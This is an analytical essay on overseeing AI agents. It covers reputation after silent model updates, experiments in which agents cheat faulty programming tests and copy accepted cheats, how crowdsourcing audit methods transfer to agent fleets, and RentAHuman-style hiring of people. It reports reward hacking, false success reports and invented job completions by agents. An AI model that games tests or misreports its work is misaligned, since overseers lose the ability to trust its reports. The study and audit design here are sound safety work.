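A model update can make an agent's reputation out of date, along with its earlier audit results. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) separates the model an agent runs on from the agent's external identity, such as its stored memory. An operator can replace the model and keep the rest, including the reputation.

A lifetime average reacts slowly to such a change. Suppose an agent has completed 980 of 1,000 jobs correctly, and an update lowers its success rate to 80%. After 50 more jobs, its score will still be about 97%.

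The overseer may not know about the update. *Silent Updates* (2026) describes research showing that commercial models can change without notice, so the model in use may not be the one in the published documents. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small test in which a program written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a security check the next. The paper suggests a hidden change as a possible cause, but one program is weak evidence because a model's answers also vary by chance.

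According to *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), traditional reputation systems assume that identities are fairly stable and don't account for an agent's code being replaced. A platform could tie each score to one version of the model, its instructions and its tools. The platform would then rely on the operator to disclose each change, unless it regularly gave the agent planted tasks and checked whether the results changed.

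In ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and reviews are linked to that identity. Someone could therefore buy a well-reviewed identity and use it for any model.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that see each other's work can also learn to cheat from it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which AI agents solved programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

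When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents running the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which an automatic check had marked "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the rise from 7% came from a sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid showed that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. In a later experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

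Rejecting a cheat didn't always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Agents may have taken an "accepted" label as permission, but even a rejected cheat showed them how to pass the test. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before a cheat was accepted than afterward. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% when it marked the cheat as accepted.

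When agents check one another, one mistaken acceptance can turn into a shared error. If most of a team copies the same cheat, a majority vote will favour it. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. The experiments don't show that reviewers become lenient, since the AI reviewer caught nearly every cheat. Vaid doesn't report how a reviewer behaves after seeing other reviewers accept cheats.

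Every task was a programming problem, so the 94% can't be used as an estimate for robots. A more relevant physical test would give a team of filter-changing robots a broken pressure sensor that rejects every correctly fitted filter, and a log showing that one robot passed by blocking part of the airflow. Copying that trick would take some skill, whereas Vaid's agents only had to write a few lines of code. A shared log of accepted but unchecked reports may be the more serious risk, because any robot could copy a false "done" without skill.

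## How far experience with human workers applies to AI agents

Platforms and inspectors developed audits, repeated tasks and reputation scores for people. The case for using them on AI agents is an argument by analogy:

1. The overseer is absent when the work takes place.
2. Checking the work costs more than reading a report about it.
3. The report affects the worker's reward.
4. Spatial crowdsourcing met these conditions with people, and its methods worked.
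5. AI agents that act in the physical world meet the same conditions.
6. Therefore the methods will also work on AI agents.

### Testing the premises

A manager who hires a technician to work on a roof can't see the roof or what the technician did there. The manager can see much more of a robot's work, because the operator can save every camera image, command and sensor reading. But a robot with a complete log can still deliver a parcel to the wrong floor. If an AI agent orders the parcel online, then like the manager it isn't present at the delivery, and its log contains only messages.

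The premise that checks are costly holds when a check requires a visit, but not in simulation, where a program can check every report almost for free. Developers can measure an agent's honesty on thousands of simulated tasks before it touches a real filter, which no platform can do with a courier. They still need some visits, because agents can do much worse on real equipment, as Claude Code did in RUIBench.

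The premise about reward is the weakest. A deployed agent has no wages to lose and no use for saved effort, although rewards may have shaped its reports during training. Many false reports also don't save work. The agents in RUIBench had usually tried to do the task, and they claimed success after doing it badly.

The methods also had only limited success with people. Bluetooth witnesses missed most of the fake photos in the McSense study, VALID's warnings soon stopped improving couriers' reports, and the teachers' daily photographs worked mainly because pay depended on them.

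Even if all the premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. They establish that people and agents pose the same problem, but whether a method that works on people also works on agents depends on why it works. A fine deters people because they expect to lose money. A majority vote helps when voters make different mistakes, and a reputation is informative when the person who earned it does the next job. For each method, the argument needs an extra premise that the same condition holds for AI agents, and several of those premises are false.

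### What is easier with agents, and what is harder

An operator can rerun an agent. If a robot reports success when a filter slot is empty, the operator can give the same version of the model the same images and instructions 200 times. If it reports success in 190 of those runs, the error will probably recur on any roof that looks similar. If it does so in only four, a second reading of the images would probably have prevented the false report. The operator can also change one thing at a time between runs, such as the wording of the final command. However, reruns repeat only the decision to report, not the grasp that failed.

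An overseer has a different advantage with human workers, who often know when their reports are false. The student at home knows that the photo is fake, so a penalty or a direct question might get the student to admit it, though few of the McSense cheats did. A robot that has misread an image may not have the correct answer to give, even if there is a penalty for false reports.

Copies of an agent also fail together, which affects how a company should schedule its audits. Suppose 100 technicians each change one filter a day, and each independently has a 5% chance of sending a false report. Ten audits on one day have a 40% chance of finding at least one false report (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Suppose instead that 100 robots run the same model, and on 5% of days something such as a new filter label causes them all to falsely report success. The average number of false reports is the same, but ten audits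 on one day have only a 5% chance of finding any. Doing one audit a day for ten days raises the chance back to 40%.

Real fleets probably fall between these two cases. The extra risk does have a benefit for the company. If one audit fails on a bad day and the company recognises the common cause, it can find all 100 false reports, whereas catching one dishonest technician reveals little about the other 99.

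### Which methods transfer

| Method | Does it transfer? | Reason, and any change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Post-conditions, one-time codes and sensors in the equipment | Yes | They test the filter, whoever fitted it |
| Distance bounding and checks for impossible journeys | Yes | They test where a device was, and a robot can carry one |
| Weighting the results of targeted and random audits | Yes | The arithmetic doesn't depend on why a report is false |
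| Random spot audits | With changes | Copies fail together and updates alter all of them, so spread audits over days and sites and start again after an update |
| Fines and deposits | With changes | The agent has no money to lose, so charge the operator or use the audit result in training |
| Planted tasks | With changes | Copies make bulk testing cheap, but an agent may recognise the test, so compare the results with hidden audits of real tasks |
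| Reputation scores | With changes | A new model can inherit an old name, so keep a separate score for each version |
| Giving one task to several workers | With changes | Use accurate models with separate cameras, or include a person |
| Majority votes among copies of one model | No | The copies make nearly the same errors |
| Paying copies of one model to agree | No | They can agree by making the same guess |
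| Threatening the agent with dismissal | No | It has no income to protect |

Methods that examine the filter or the device also work for AI agents because they do not depend on the worker's character. Problems arise with methods that rely on what workers want, or on workers being separate people.

The last row is the least certain, because a warning might still change an agent's reports. Developers would have to test whether it does, rather than infer it from how fines affect people.

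### When an agent hires a person

Some tasks involve both kinds of worker, because an AI agent can hire a person and pass on that person's report. The best-known marketplace for this is RentAHuman, which Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched in February 2026. Its website lists more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries. *RentAHuman*, a profile by the company's investor Y Combinator, describes a team of three and "live deployments" that include an AI-managed laundromat.

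Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, explains how an agent is supposed to find a worker. The agent searches profiles by location and hourly rate, then messages someone directly or posts a listing, which RentAHuman calls a bounty. To get paid, the worker has to upload "proof of presence" for the agent to review, typically a photo with a location tag or a cryptographic timestamp.

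A photo with a location tag and a timestamp doesn't prove that a worker did the task. The tag usually comes from the worker's own phone, and the timestamp doesn't establish what the picture shows. The agent both hires the worker and judges the proof, so an agent that tends to accept failures as successes will pay for failed work.

It is unclear how much work the marketplace has handled. Tani told Becher that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs by March. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) retells an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit that casts doubt on that figure. The researcher Christopher Helm found the platform's internal data open to anyone and downloaded 500,000 profiles in February. More than 400,000 were duplicates, and every profile showed zero "Total Bookings".

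Artificial Studio sells AI tools and contrasts them with RentAHuman, so it isn't a neutral source. The zeros in the bookings column may also leave out people who were paid through bounties, because the platform's software handles bounties separately from direct bookings. But nobody outside the company seems to have checked the 5,500 jobs either.

The number of jobs on offer is also easy to misread. Becher counts 11,300 active bounties for about 590,000 workers. When Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded the public listings on 20 February, they found only 303. Those listings had places for 12,049 workers, the same number the homepage gave for total bounties. One listing can offer 500 places, so Becher's figure probably counts places rather than listings.

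Reporters had trouble finding work, or even an employer that was really an AI. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that Reece Rogers of WIRED offered to work for $5 an hour and heard from no agents. Rogers then applied for jobs, and an agent called Adi offered $110 for delivering flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of a start-up. When Rogers hesitated, Adi sent ten messages in 24 hours. After two days Rogers had earned nothing. Becher adds that company founders seemed to be closely directing some of the supposedly independent agents. heise online's *Rent a human* reports that people write some of the requests themselves.

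A few accounts describe agents hiring people successfully. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. Such stories need checking, because three people who had publicly claimed that a bot named Memeothy hired them told Die Zeit that they had approached the bot first, and that the deals took place on the social network X.

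Larger companies are now making it easier to hire people through AI software. In November 2026, the freelance marketplace Upwork built its service into leading AI tools, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Embeds Freelance Marketplace Inside Top AI Tools* (2026).

### Who posts the listings

Mehta and Deshkumar used account identifiers to work out how each of the 303 listings reached RentAHuman. They traced 99 (32.7%) to programmatic channels, meaning that software had posted them without using the website. Autonomous agents may have posted fewer than 99, because a person can write a script that posts listings, or more, because an agent can operate a web browser and look like a person.

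One account posted 20 listings a median of 28 seconds apart, which is some further evidence of automation. It used the display names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". Workers would have had difficulty telling whether a listing was automated, since the platform labelled the poster as "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels.

One group of seven listings required workers to phone a named organisation, such as a public library, and ask for its opening hours. Workers then had to send the answer, the number they had dialled and the time of the call to a web address. Some of the addresses pointed to a program on the poster's own computer, which Mehta and Deshkumar take as a sign that software used the answers without human review. If so, a worker who invented plausible opening hours could have put false information directly into a database.

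### What proof the listings require

In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined what workers have to reveal or do to get paid. YeckehZaare collected 981 listings on 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman. Removing advertisements and other posts that offered no task left 779. Two people independently recorded which of 13 possible requirements each listing included, and a third settled their disagreements.

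Written confirmation was the most common requirement, at 57.8% of listings. Others required proof of identity (30.9%), video (26.6%), or use of a personal account (24.4%). Only 10.7% required proof of location, so "proof of presence" is far from universal on the site.

The study also compared listings by the platform's label for the poster. The last two columns of the table exclude 31 listings labeled "other".

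| Requirement | All 779 listings | 72 labelled agent or bot | 676 labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| Photo | 37.1% | 56.9% | 35.1% |
| Repeated work or checks | 19.4% | 38.9% | 17.3% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% | 2.8% | 11.7% |
| Proof of a purchase or funds | 10.3% | 13.9% | 9.5% |

YeckehZaare treats these differences as a hypothesis, which is reasonable because the 72 listings came from only 20 display names, and one name supplied half of them. Without that name, repeated checks become less common in the agent group (8.3%) than in the human group (16.6%). The human group may also contain an unknown number of agents, if the platform still labelled most software-posted listings as human, as it did in February.

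After seeing the data, YeckehZaare created a combined measure for listings that required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks. It applied to 75.0% of the agent group and 55.3% of the human group. But physical action alone accounts for the whole 75.0%, so the agent group's figure reflects the kind of work on offer more than a demand for proof. This is as expected, since agents most need people for tasks that require a body. The two groups were about equal on YeckehZaare's overall score for how much a listing demands.

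In the agent group, 54 listings required physical action and only two required proof of location, so at least 52 of the physical tasks did not require it. Some photos show where they were taken, but a photo of an air filter usually doesn't. So few people or programs posted these listings that the figures may reflect their habits rather than those of agents in general.

The study's categories also combine material that workers are hired to produce with material that proves they did a job. A robotics company that pays someone to film household chores, for example, is buying the video itself. The figures therefore can't be used to determine how much of workers' exposure comes from verification alone.

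### Following a false report up the chain

Suppose the property manager's agent hires a technician through a marketplace to change a filter. The technician sends a photo of a new filter in the unit next door. The agent accepts the photo, releases the payment and tells the manager that the filter has been changed.

| Stage | What could catch the error | Who could answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the listing | A template that requires the unit's serial number | The agent's operator, if the number is missing |
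| The technician sends the photo | A one-time code and the serial plate in the same picture | The technician, if the instructions were clear |
| The marketplace passes it on | A search for the same photo in earlier jobs, which would catch only recycled pictures | Perhaps nobody, depending on the terms of service |
| The agent reviews it | A separate success judge that compares the photo with the post-condition | The agent's operator |
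| The agent reports to the manager | The original photo, attached to the report | The agent's operator, if the report overstates the evidence |
| The manager relies on the report | A spot audit or the pressure sensor | The manager, if a serious risk called for a check |

The agent's message, "Filter changed", also loses information by presenting the technician's claim as a fact. "The technician reports a new filter and sent this photo" would be true and would let the manager see where the claim came from.

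An agent that passes technicians' reports to a manager can remove false reports or add new ones. Suppose the manager orders 120 filter changes. Nobody accepts 20 of the jobs, and technicians report success on the other 100, falsely in 10 cases. The agent rejects six of the false reports and, by mistake, six true ones. The manager then receives 88 reports, of which four (4.5%) are false. But if the agent also claims success on 10 of the jobs that nobody accepted, the manager receives 98 reports, of which 14 (14%) are false.

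Investigating the technicians would explain only four of those 14. A better first step is to compare the agent's success reports with the marketplace's payment records. No technician was paid for the ten invented jobs, so the manager can find them without visiting a roof. The comparison would not catch the four false photos, because the agent paid for them.

The law is less useful for deciding who is responsible. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, points out that an AI agent has no legal identity. The other party to the technician's contract could be the agent's developer, the company that owns the account, or the platform. Fault is also harder to establish when the agent generates an instruction its operator never saw and couldn't have foreseen.

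Established marketplaces try to stay out of such disputes. Taskrabbit's *Global Terms of Service* disclaim control over how well tasks are done or whether they are done at all. Airtasker's *Terms and Conditions* accept no obligation to help users settle disputes and leave customers to check workers' licences. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* treats workers as independent contractors, not employees of the customer or the platform. Unless another contract assigns responsibility, the manager may have to pursue a claim against a technician whose name only the agent saw.

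Honest workers need protection from the agent as well. One of the two researchers, Mehta and Deshkumar, tested RentAHuman by applying for a small job, following an Instagram page as instructed and submitting a screenshot. The customer never accepted the application or paid, but had already gained a follower. One case can't show how common this is. A smaller marketplace, KeyWorker, lets workers ask its staff to review a rejection by an AI agent, which would have helped the six honest technicians in the example.

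### What proof costs the worker

Evidence that protects an overseer can expose the person who supplies it. A technician who uploads an identity card and a location history for one filter change can't take them back. The median pay in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample was $25 per worker. YeckehZaare notes that some people have to travel to a place just to photograph the result of a task they could otherwise do remotely.

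Workers also have to trust whoever stores the evidence. PointGuard AI's *RentAHuman Agentic Marketplace Leak Exposes 187K User Emails* reports that a badly configured database exposed 187,714 email addresses to the public in March 2026, along with user numbers and payment identifiers. A similar leak of identity cards and home addresses would do much more harm.

Proof that a task was done can expose people who never agreed to take part in it. The JURIST commentary describes a hypothetical agent that splits the surveillance of one person into small errands. One worker notes when the person leaves a building, another photographs an address, and a third records which car is parked outside. Each record is good evidence that the worker did the errand, but together they reveal where the person lives and works. Mehta and Deshkumar found a similar listing that asked workers to find a named individual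 in San Francisco and approach them in person.

Overseers still have good reasons to want this information. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts on platforms that pay people to train AI. If someone buys an account, the platform may have checked one person's identity while another does the work. Without proof of identity, a technician the platform has banned for faking jobs can return under a new name. A customer letting a stranger into a building also has a right to know who is coming.

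The two sides conflict less when each piece of proof addresses a particular doubt. To find out whether the filter is new, the manager needs a code, a serial plate and a pressure reading, none of which reveals much about the technician. The marketplace could check the technician's licence once, give the manager only the result, and then delete its copy so that a leak would expose less. The manager also needs to know that the phone was at the building during the job, but not where the technician went that evening.

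Some of the conflict remains, because deleting evidence quickly protects workers' privacy but also deprives them of a defence if a customer complains a month later. If a platform stores no identities, recognising a worker banned for cheating will be hard. A strict identity check seems reasonable for a medicine delivery, where a false report could injure someone, if the worker learns about the check before accepting the job. The check is much harder to justify for another job on RentAHuman, counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour, because a wrong count would probably hurt no one.
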